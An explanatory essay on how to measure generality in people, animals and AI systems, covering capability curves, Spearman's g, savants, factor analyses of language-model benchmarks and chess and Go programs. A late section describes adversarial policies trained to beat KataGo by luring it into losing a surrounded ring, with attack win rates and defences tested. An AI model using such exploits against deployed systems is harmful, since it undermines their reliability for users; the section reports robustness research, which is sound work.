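In the largest experiment, 496 people each tried 23 mazes. Each maze was a lattice with yellow dots, and a person succeeded by finding a route that collected as many dots as possible. Difficulty depended on features of the maze such as its size, the density of the dots and the number of steps. The correlation between capability and normalised generality was 0.03, so people who could solve harder mazes were, on average, no more or less even in their results than anyone else. With only 23 mazes per person, a few careless slips could noticeably change someone's measured generality. Such noise pulls correlations towards zero, so the true correlation may be somewhat stronger.

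About 13% of these people did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some of them used a strategy that suits only certain mazes, such as staying near the middle. The maze results also show how individual generality differs from a general factor. No single factor accounted for more than about 12% of the variance in the group's scores, yet some people in the group were very general.

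In the letter-series test, 48 people and 12 programs had to continue or complete sequences of letters. Difficulty was measured by combining the length of a program with the logarithm of the number of steps it takes to run. Among the people, capability and normalised generality correlated at 0.36, so more capable people also tended to be more general. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions, in which the letters advance by regular steps, reached high capability but were less general than most people. They solved some difficult series of this type but missed simple series that followed other patterns. One of them had higher capability and lower generality than one of the human participants.

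This is the clearest evidence that capability and generality can diverge in individuals. The difficulty measure came from computation, so the programs' low generality can't be explained simply by a scale built from human mistakes. Not all the programs had low generality. MagicHaskeller, which writes short programs to fit examples and was not designed for letter series, fell near the middle of the human range on both measures.

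A test of object recognition gave a very different correlation, 0.92. The data came from an earlier study of people, rhesus macaques and six artificial neural networks. Each participant saw a distorted picture of an object for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two clear pictures showed the same object. The distortions determined the difficulty. People had the highest capability and generality. People and macaques were reliable on the easiest pictures, but none of the networks was.

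Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the study's design alone may have produced the high correlation. The range of difficulty was small, and the results were averages for eight groups, one of which combined 1,472 people and another only five macaques. When even the hardest pictures are fairly easy, a capable group succeeds on almost all of them, so its curve can hardly be uneven. The correlation of 0.92 is therefore weak evidence that more capable systems are also more general.

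The correlations in the other tests ranged from −0.32 to 0.32. Those tests included 53 orangutans solving physical problems, 23 AI systems playing video games and ten rats trying to remember up to 72 smells. Researchers had often scored the smell test by counting a rat's correct answers before its first mistake, which assumes that memory works up to a limit and then fails. The rats' curves were nearly flat, with no sharp fall at any limit. Across all the tests, people tended to be more general than the other groups, with some exceptions. For example, on one benchmark of learning from rewards, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

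Each test covered only one family of tasks, which limits what the results can show about general intelligence. For two computer chess championships, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used each opponent's final score as the measure of difficulty, so a program was general if it beat the weak opponents and lost only to the strong ones. The average normalised generality was 0.73 at one championship and 0.41 at the other. Programs that could only play chess counted as fairly general because every task was a chess game. Hernández-Orallo had already noted that a system can be general within a test but highly specialised compared with the tasks outside it. The same formula would work for a much broader set of tasks, but the tester would need a single scale of difficulty for tasks as different as playing a chess position, filling in a tax form and handling a quarrel.

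### How much depends on the difficulty scale

Changing the scale can change an agent's scores even when the tasks stay in the same order of difficulty. Suppose a tester replaces each difficulty *h* with *h*²/10, which still runs from 0 to 10. Ann's limit, and so her capability, falls from 5 to 2.5. Ben's capability stays at 5, and Cal's rises to 7.5. The three agents tied on the old scale, but Cal comes first on the new one.

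Stretching the scale leaves a clean step or a flat line intact, so their normalised generality stays at +1, 0 and −1. Most real curves have neither shape, so stretching the scale would change their generality too. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that even switching to a logarithmic scale changes the area under the curve, but he thinks some scales are more meaningful than others, especially if their units can be added together.

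Using a different measure of difficulty can reorder the tasks, which can also change which system is the most general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this with 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species from petal and sepal measurements. They first rated a flower as harder when more of its ten most similar flowers belonged to another species. They then rated difficulty by the number of branching questions a decision tree needs to reach an answer.

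| Difficulty scale | Most capable | Most general | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar flowers | Neural network | Decision tree combined with a simple probability method | −0.32 |
| Decision-tree questions | Linear discriminant | Support vector machine | 0.11 |

Both scales are reasonable, but the choice of scale changes which program counts as the most general, even though the flowers were the same.

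Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that the choice of scale matters a great deal. They recommend basing difficulty on features of the task or on the resources needed to solve it, so that the scale doesn't depend on which agents take the test. They also want tests to include tasks so easy that everyone succeeds and tasks so hard that everyone fails. They think it may even be possible to develop a universal measure of difficulty.

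The 2018 report gives a fuller reply, which defines a task's difficulty as the complexity of its simplest solution. This definition still depends on a reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's does. But a 9-bit change in complexity moves a task only 9 units along the difficulty scale, whereas in their formula it multiplies the task's weight. Hernández-Orallo argues that the choice of machine therefore matters less, particularly for highly capable agents, whose curves extend much further than any such shift.

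This is an improvement, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the limit on the shift applies to each task separately, so two tasks can move by different amounts and change places. Hernández-Orallo accepts that two reference machines might produce very different capability and generality scores. He suggests reducing bias in other ways, such as using equipment that is new to everyone or building problems from unfamiliar, abstract elements. A generality score is therefore best read together with the scale it is based on, and a ranking that holds on several sensible scales deserves more trust than one found on only one.

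### Acquired skill and learning ability

The experiments measured what participants could do when tested, regardless of how they had acquired the ability. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this "actual" performance, as opposed to the potential to learn new skills. A system that had stopped learning altogether could still get the highest generality score.

Hernández-Orallo works out what it would take to reach that score with stored answers alone. If the difficulty of a task is the length of its shortest solution in bits, there are 2^h possible solutions at difficulty *h*. An agent that stored every solution up to difficulty ψ would need at least (ψ − 1) × 2^(ψ+1) + 2 bits, assuming that the solutions had no parts in common:

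| Highest difficulty covered | Storage needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 18,000 bits |
| 20 | about 40 million bits |
| 30 | about 62 billion bits |

A system that learns can be much smaller than one that stores every solution, although it needs data and time to work each one out. As with Block's conversation machine, broad success on hard tasks makes pure storage an unlikely explanation. That success doesn't show that the system can still learn, since all the learning could have happened before the test.

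The two measures could in principle cover learning ability, but the tasks would have to test how well an agent acquires a skill. Their difficulty would depend on what the agent already knew and how much practice and teaching it received. Skills also build on one another (an animal has to recognise food before it can learn to find it), so a network of dependencies would have to replace the single scale of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues leave this for future research.

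### Curves for language models

In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues described large language models as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks. The models have since become far more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that match or exceed experts on many benchmarks but can still be derailed by simple errors in long projects. It calls their abilities "jagged". Plotting their success against task difficulty could show how much of this unevenness comes from failures on easy tasks.

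Researchers who have since applied such curves to language models have used the capability measure more than the generality measure. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, drew curves for 15 models on 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. They had a language model, GPT-4o, rate 16,108 existing test questions for each demand, on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, each step up meant that about a tenth as many people could answer the question. To isolate each demand, they left out of its curve any questions that demanded more of some other ability.

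A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, which normally equals the area under the curve. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for natural science and answered 62% of the questions on that curve correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would push this average below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. The ability score also doesn't depend on which other models take the test. These are two of the advantages the 2021 method was meant to have. The common anchor also lets researchers compare difficulty across subjects, though only in terms of what people find hard.

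The curves are less suited to measuring generality. Zhou and colleagues fit a smooth S-shaped curve to each model's results and anchor it at zero success for extremely high demands. The curve can be steep or shallow, but it can't show that a model fails easy questions and passes harder ones, as Cal does. The 2021 measure can, because it uses the results at each difficulty directly.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses ability scores from these curves to help decide which models count as general-purpose under the European Union's AI Act. It judges generality by the average score across four areas of ability or by the number of areas that reach a pass mark. Llama 3.1 405B averages 3.73, so it qualifies if the pass mark is 3.5 but not if it is 4. At 4.5, only one of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, qualifies.

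This may be a practical rule for regulators, but it combines generality and capability, which the 2021 measures separate. A system that could do everything up to level 3 in all four areas, but nothing above that level, would be perfectly general and still fail the rule. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* quotes a similar definition, which counts the tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. Under either definition, a system can count as more general just by getting better at hard tasks.

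Dhar and colleagues do keep the idea of a separate generality score. They argue that an average can't distinguish a model that fails only trivial tasks from one that fails only the hardest. Their formula for spread, however, differs from the 2021 formula that they cite. It measures how far an agent's successes lie from the average difficulty of those successes:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² × ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is that average difficulty, which is 2.5 for Ann and 7.5 for Cal. Both get a spread of about 3.2, because their successes are equally clustered. The formula therefore gives the same generality to an agent that solves only the easiest half of the tasks and one that solves only the hardest half. It also gives Ann a lower generality if she improves enough to solve everything up to difficulty 10. It can't replace the 2021 measure, which was designed to reward an agent for covering the easy tasks.

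*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares AI systems across eight abilities. The systems' profiles had broadly the same shape but differed in overall level, with two Gemini 3 models the highest. Factual memory, language, and social understanding were among the strongest abilities. Planning, working out which means will achieve an end, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight were among the weakest. If more capable systems have much the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as less capable ones, then greater capability doesn't by itself make a system's abilities more even. But these profiles show differences between abilities, and a model with an uneven profile could still solve every easy task within each ability.

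## Does high ability in one area imply ability in others among people?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, found this pattern in children's school results and argued that a single general ability lay behind it. Psychologists call the pattern the *positive manifold*, meaning that every test in a varied set correlates positively with every other. It is a good reason to expect a brilliant mathematician to be articulate as well. But a correlation within a group allows for exceptions and may not hold in a different group.

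### Extracting a single factor

The table gives Spearman's correlations for four of his six measures. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that neither helps predict the other. The numbers in brackets are the correlations that a single factor predicts.

| | Loading | French | Maths | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.96 | 0.83 (0.84) | 0.70 (0.72) | 0.63 (0.62) |
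| French | 0.88 | | 0.67 (0.66) | 0.57 (0.57) |
| Maths | 0.75 | | | 0.51 (0.48) |
| Music | 0.65 | | | |

A test's *loading* is its correlation with the general factor. If two tests have nothing in common except that factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings, so loadings can be calculated from correlations. For example, the classics–French correlation (0.83) times the classics–maths correlation (0.70), divided by the French–maths correlation (0.67), is about 0.87. The loadings for French and maths cancel out, leaving the square of the loading for classics, which is therefore about 0.93. Other trios of subjects give slightly different answers, so factor analysis finds the set of loadings that most closely reproduces all the correlations at once.

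The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for. This share is 56% for maths and averages 63% across Spearman's six measures. For larger and more varied sets of tests, the average is usually 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

The pattern also holds outside Western schools. In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) reanalysed 97 samples containing 52,340 people. The initial analysis found a single factor in 71 samples, and 23 of the other 26 produced several factors that were correlated enough to yield one general factor. The first factor explained 45.9% of the variance on average. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 Ecuadorian adults took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations between the tests were positive.

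Finding one factor in every dataset doesn't prove that it is the same factor each time, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Comparing different sets of tests gives better evidence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites research in which general factors from independently built test batteries correlated above 0.95.

Even so, *g* leaves about half the variance unexplained, so high ability in one area makes high ability in another more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.5 and both follow a bell curve. Someone two standard deviations above average on one (the top 2%) will typically be in the top 16% on the other, but about one in eight such people will be below average on it.

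### What might produce the correlations

The *g* factor summarises the correlations whatever their cause. There are three main views on whether it also corresponds to something in the mind or brain.

Spearman thought high ability in one area implies ability in others. He described a "mental energy" that all mental work draws on, alongside abilities specific to each task. Later supporters proposed that the shared factor was processing speed, the efficiency of neurons, or a particular network of brain regions.

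On a second account, called mutualism, there is no general capacity. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, showed that correlations can arise purely because abilities help one another to develop. A child with a large vocabulary may follow arithmetic lessons more easily, for example, and arithmetic may in turn help with other kinds of reasoning. In a simple version with two abilities, each ends up at a level that depends on its own limit and on the other ability:

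x₁ = K₁ + m × x₂

x₂ = K₂ + m × x₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are the final levels, K₁ and K₂ are the levels each ability would reach alone, and *m* is how strongly each ability helps the other. If K₁ and K₂ vary equally from person to person but are unrelated, the final levels will still correlate at 2m/(1 + m²). When *m* is 0.3, the correlation is 0.55, which is well within the usual range for mental tests.

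A third explanation is that test scores correlate because the tests use some of the same mental processes. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made an early version of this argument in 1916. If there were 100 independent and equally important processes, and each test used a random 50, any two tests would share about 25. Their scores would then correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5, even though no process was used by every test.

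Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway refined this idea in their 2016 process overlap theory. They argue that some processes, such as controlling attention and holding information in mind, are needed for far more tests than others. These processes can act as a bottleneck, so a person with excellent spatial ability may still fail a spatial puzzle because they lose track of its parts. On this theory, *g* results from the overlap and does not cause good performance.

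The three accounts have different implications for an injury that directly damages only one ability:

| Explanation | Injury in adulthood | Injury in early childhood |
|---|---|---|
| One capacity | Other abilities survive if the general capacity is intact | The same |
| Mutual help | Other abilities survive at first but may weaken later | Other abilities develop less fully |
| Overlapping processes | Other abilities suffer if they use the damaged process | The same |

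The mutualism row follows from the equations. If K₁ is 10, K₂ is 6 and *m* is 0.3, the second ability normally reaches 9.9. If an early injury prevents the first ability from developing, the second stops at 6. Taken literally, the equations also imply that if an adult lost the first ability, the second would fall towards 6. But if abilities help each other only while they are growing, the second ability would stay at 9.9.

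Any of these accounts allows for an adult who loses speech after a stroke but can still solve visual puzzles. Hebb observed that brain damage at birth did broader harm than damage in adulthood. This fits mutualism well but isn't decisive, because an injury at birth might also have damaged a general capacity or a widely used process.

### Multiple intelligences

Howard Gardner, an American psychologist, argued in his 1983 book *Frames of Mind* that people have seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising plants, animals and other things in nature. Gardner relied less on test scores than on evidence such as whether brain damage can destroy or spare an ability on its own and whether some people excel at it alone.

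Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, reply that most of these abilities correlate. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. Most of the linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests loaded substantially on a single factor, while the tests of bodily skill had much lower loadings.

Gardner's defenders can answer that written tests all require language and logic, so the format might create the correlations. This may be true of some tests, but it doesn't easily explain Spearman's results for pitch discrimination, which depends on the ear. He found a correlation of 0.66 between pitch discrimination and performance in classics, although his sample was small.

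The existence of *g* also doesn't mean that a person who has one ability must have the others. In a large 1993 survey of factor studies, the psychologist John Carroll arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid and crystallized intelligence in the middle, and narrow ones at the bottom. Brain damage could destroy a narrow ability in one person while the correlations held across the population. Gardner seems right that people can have one ability without another, but the test results count against the stronger claim that the abilities are independent.

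### Savants

The clearest human examples of uneven ability are *savants*, people with one skill far above the rest of their abilities. They often also have autism or an intellectual disability. In 1965 the psychiatrist William Horwitz and colleagues described identical twins, George and Charles, whose IQs were between 60 and 70. (The average is 100, and about 98% of people score above 70.) The twins couldn't reliably add or subtract, but they could quickly name the weekday of a given date, and George could do this for dates thousands of years apart.

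Memory alone is unlikely to explain so wide a range, but the calendar has regularities that greatly reduce how much someone has to remember. Weekdays repeat every 28 years, except across most century years. For example, 31 July fell on a Friday in 1914, 1942, 1970 and 1998. The whole calendar repeats every 400 years, because 400 years contain 146,097 days, or exactly 20,871 weeks. Someone who has picked up these patterns can extend a small stock of remembered dates almost without limit.

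*In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information* reports that savants learn calendar rules after seeing only a limited number of calendars, without consciously following a procedure. They can also use the rules in reverse, listing the years in which March begins on a Friday as quickly as they name the weekday of a date. This is good evidence that they can find rules, and therefore have some ability to learn, though only in a very small area.

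*Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* describes calendar calculation as an acquired skill that usually develops through an obsessive interest in calendars. The mathematicians Alexander Aitken and John Conway also had this skill. Most people may lack it mainly because they have no reason to practice it so much.

A man known as Christopher had a much broader skill than calendar calculation. In their 1995 book *The Mind of a Savant*, the linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli reported that he could read, write and communicate in 15 to 20 languages. His scores on non-verbal intelligence tests ranged from 42 to 76, but he scored 121 on an English vocabulary test. He couldn't look after himself and had trouble finding his way around.

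Christopher's skill went beyond remembering words. Smith and Tsimpli taught him an invented language that mixed ordinary grammar with rules found in no human language. He learned many of the ordinary parts but failed to learn some of the unnatural rules that students could work out. Neither he nor the students discovered a rule that placed an ending on the third word of a sentence. He seems to have been good at learning material that resembled natural language and much worse at learning other kinds of pattern.

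Estimates of how common savants are depend on the definition. In a 1978 survey by the psychologist Bernard Rimland, parents reported special abilities in about 10% of autistic children. Patricia Howlin and colleagues studied 137 autistic people in 2009 and put the figure at 28.5%, but they counted anyone with either an outstanding skill reported by parents or an exceptional score on part of an intelligence test. Savants seem to be much rarer among people with intellectual disabilities in general. A 1977 survey of institutions in the United States found a rate of about 1 in 2,000 residents.

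The range of savant skills is also wider than in the famous cases. In one group described in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, five people reported a skill in maths, five in memory and four in absolute pitch, while none reported calendar calculation. On average, they were no better at mental arithmetic than autistic people without savant skills or a comparison group. All three groups averaged between 19.1 and 19.4 with little spread, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

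The older term for a savant, "idiot savant", was insulting and usually inaccurate. The modern label depends on a person's other abilities as much as on the skill itself, since nobody calls Conway a savant for doing what George did. Some general ability may also be needed for a savant skill, although the label may suggest that the two are unrelated. In Howlin's study, nobody with a non-verbal IQ below 50 met the criteria for a savant skill.

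Savants show that a person can be excellent in one area and well below average in most others. They still have a much wider range of abilities than a chess program. The savant Christopher, for example, could hold a conversation, recognise people and get around familiar places, even though he did poorly on many tests.

### Does the correlation carry over to machines?

Researchers have run the same kind of factor analysis on language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a public leaderboard of open models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* drew on developers'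 reports and outside evaluations. All four found one dominant factor:

| Study | Models | Tests | Share explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of shared variance |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variance |

These figures look higher than the human ones, but some of them aren't directly comparable. Shared variance excludes whatever is specific to a single test, so the largest factor accounts for a bigger share of it than of the total variance. The figures also depend on which tests are included. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed a more varied collection of 39 benchmarks and found that the first component explained only about half the variance.

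Studies also differ in how many factors they find. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and found several skill factors, eight by Zhu's count. Zhu notes that the number depends on both the data and the rule for deciding which factors to keep. In Zhu's own analysis, benchmarks based on paid work, such as office tasks and coding, did not form a separate factor, but three factors predicted models' scores on those benchmarks slightly better than a single index did, explaining 81% of the variance instead of 77%.

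### Scale, release dates and shared training

A strong common factor could appear in language models' benchmark scores even if the models had no general ability. Suppose older models average 30% on each of two benchmarks and an equal number of newer ones average 80%. Within each generation, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two benchmarks are uncorrelated. If we pool the generations, the correlation is about 0.86. Similarly, if a psychologist tested toddlers and adults together, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary.

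Real comparisons do pool models in this way. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but the models tested on one of those benchmarks range from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Researchers can adjust for this by comparing each model with others of its age or size. The dominant factor then shrinks but doesn't disappear. Adjusting for release date reduced its share from 90% to 77% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and from 74.5% to 59.6% in Zhu's study, although Zhu's result was uncertain enough to be consistent with no change. When Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

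Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for size. When a model of the scores included size and allowed for the S-shaped way accuracy rises, two large factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But allowing for the S-shape alone gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the change doesn't show that size was responsible for the original factor.

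The factor can be real even if it is correlated with model size or release date. Larger and newer models may really be better at many things, just as adults are better than toddlers at most tasks. Adjusting for release date removes some of this real improvement, as Zhu acknowledges.

Shared training is harder to adjust for. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they acquire many of the same skills together. Developers also know which benchmarks matter and work on many of them at once. In addition, many entries on public leaderboards aren't independent cases. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and noted that many were modified versions of a few base models. This is the problem with machine populations that Hernández-Orallo raised.

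Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

A smaller second component in Epoch AI's data separates models that do well at using computers and carrying out long tasks, but less well at vision and advanced maths, from models with the opposite pattern. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end, and several OpenAI models were at the other. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and long tasks and its models had not become exceptional at maths as a by-product. The component was only borderline significant, so the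 evidence is weak.

A test that predicts general ability in people may not do so in machines. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual pattern puzzles, has one of the highest loadings on the human *g* factor, at around 0.80. Haznitrama and colleagues gave a picture version to ten language models and found a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true figure could be quite different, but the result is a reason not to assume that the human correlation applies. An IQ score is evidence of breadth only in a population where the abilities have been shown to correlate. If someone wrote a program solely to solve Raven's puzzles, a perfect score would not be evidence of its vocabulary.

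## Is a machine or animal that excels at one task intelligent?

Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, was strong at chess, but that strength was no evidence of any other ability. It couldn't pick up a chess piece, so a person moved the pieces for it. In *The implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997) estimated that it searched about 18 billion positions in the three minutes available for an average move.

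The search listed Deep Blue's possible moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line and worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move. A shortcut called alpha-beta search let it skip most of this work. Suppose that after move A the opponent's best reply leaves Deep Blue with a score of +1, and that the first reply it examines after move B leaves it with −2. The opponent would choose that reply or a more damaging one, so B is worth at most −2, and Deep Blue can reject it without examining the other replies.

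The scores came from features that people had chosen, such as the safety of the king and the arrangement of the pawns. Deep Blue's designers built about 8,000 of these features into its chess chips and also gave it a library of opening moves and tables of solved endgames. None of this helps in another game such as Go, which has no kings or pawns. Alpha-beta search can be used in other games, and the strongest shogi programs used it, but engineers had to write new rules and features for them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about chess programs in general.

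### One method and three players

AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind, replaced the handmade features with a neural network. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. At first its numbers are random. The program plays against itself, running 800 simulated lines of play before each move, and this search usually finds better moves than the network alone. After each game, training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides the next search.

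| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Moves the network can represent | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |

The training took hours because 5,000 specialised chips generated games at once. A person who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. These figures come from the 2017 experiments. The final version, described in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, trained for 13 days on Go. In a 1,000-game match against the leading chess program, Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

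DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (2018), described "a single system" that had taught itself chess, shogi and Go. That description fits the training procedure, but the procedure produced a separate network for each game. The chess network could not play shogi at all, because it has no output for putting a captured piece back on the board, as shogi players can.

*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. The generality belongs to the training method, and each player it produces is as narrow as Deep Blue. In Chollet's terms, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the three networks are its skill programs.

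The method has limits of its own. It needs the exact rules of the game, which it uses to simulate future positions, and it can fail on a game that is much simpler than chess. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player takes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Perfect play follows from a short rule:

1. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column.
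2. If some column has an odd number of 1s, make a move that leaves every column with an even number.
3. If every column is already even, the player to move will lose against a perfect opponent.

With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column is odd. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 turns 011 into 001 and makes every column even.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. It learned to play well with a few heaps but not with ten, although the researchers had expected a capable learner to handle more than 50. On larger boards, the network's estimate of who would win was no better than a guess. They attribute this to a difference between the games: in chess and Go, part of the board usually gives some hint about who is ahead, whereas in Nim, hiding a small part of the position can remove all the information about the winner.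 A network that has learned most of the pattern may therefore do no better than one that has learned none of it, so partial progress gives it little help in learning the rest.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

A program can beat every human at a game and still play some positions very badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only how to beat it, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training did.

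The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million steps, which takes more than an hour per move on good home equipment, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker played Go so poorly that amateurs could beat it.

Go players capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the attacker first makes a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

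People can use the same trick. A Go expert on the team learned it from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a lead so large that a human professional who had it would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. This worked against the original attacker, which in one test won none of 50 games. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested a later version of this defence and two others. Each time they trained a new attacker against the defended program, which ran at 65,536 search steps per move:

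| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice games that start from known ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The third defence replaced the usual type of network, which builds up its picture of the board from small patches and was suspected of being unable to keep track of a large ring. This didn't solve the problem. A mixed design in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) recognised the rings better, but Tseng and colleagues note that it was still vulnerable to some of them.

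The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. One attacker won 81% of games against the program with nine rounds of training when it used 512 search steps, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

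### Missing intelligence or a blind spot?

People have blind spots too. They still see optical illusions after learning how they work, and strong chess players sometimes overlook a simple checkmate. Nobody has searched for a grandmaster's weaknesses by playing a huge number of games against a copy of the grandmaster that forgets each one. Such a search might well find some. KataGo's weakness was also hard to find by ordinary means, since enthusiasts and professionals had used the program for about three years, apparently without anyone exploiting it.

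But a novice can learn to defend against the ring from a short explanation, and a person who lost to it twice would probably be suspicious the third time. KataGo's network doesn't change during play, so it can keep losing the same way indefinitely. This inability to learn during play would matter less if the network had learned the right idea in training, but the retrained versions apparently had not. They defended well against the rings they had trained against but lost to rings with a different size or a different group inside, which people find about equally easy to handle. The networks seem to have learned particular shapes instead of the general fact that a player can capture a ring like any other group.

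A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could remove, or a huge number of errors. Later experiments give some support to both answers. New attacks kept working, which suggests many errors, but most of the reliable ones were variations on the ring, so a single missing concept could explain most of them. In at least one exception, the attack led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit and won 91% of games at 512 search steps.

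The exploits are good evidence that KataGo is less general within Go than its results against people suggest. Like Cal, the invented agent who solved only the harder half of the tasks, it succeeds in very difficult positions and fails in some easy ones. Chess programs have a similar weakness. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) mentions collections of peculiar chess problems that superhuman programs fail to solve even though people can reason out the answers. KataGo still outplays professionals in ordinary games, but whether such uneven skill counts as intelligence depends on how one defines the word.

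### What to say about a calculator

One view is that excellence at a hard task is intelligence in that domain. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), McDermott called Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent because it knew a great deal about a very narrow area. People credit a human chess champion with intelligence for choosing good moves, so giving a machine no credit for choosing better ones looks like a double standard. The blog post *Happy Deep Blue Day* (2006) argues that the standard keeps moving. People once regarded doing lots of arithmetic as very intelligent behaviour, but stopped once a watch could do it.

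The change of mind may still have been reasonable. Skill at arithmetic is a sign of wider ability in a person but not in a watch, so anyone who valued it mainly as a sign of that ability had good reason to stop valuing it.

On the opposing view, intelligence requires coping with tasks one was not built for. The main argument for it, which Block and Chollet both made, is that the credit for a ready-made solution belongs to the people who worked it out. Deep Blue is a problem for this view because its engineers had never seen most of the positions it met, yet it chose good moves in them. A supporter who denies that this counts has to say that a new chess position isn't a new task, which requires some way of telling tasks apart.

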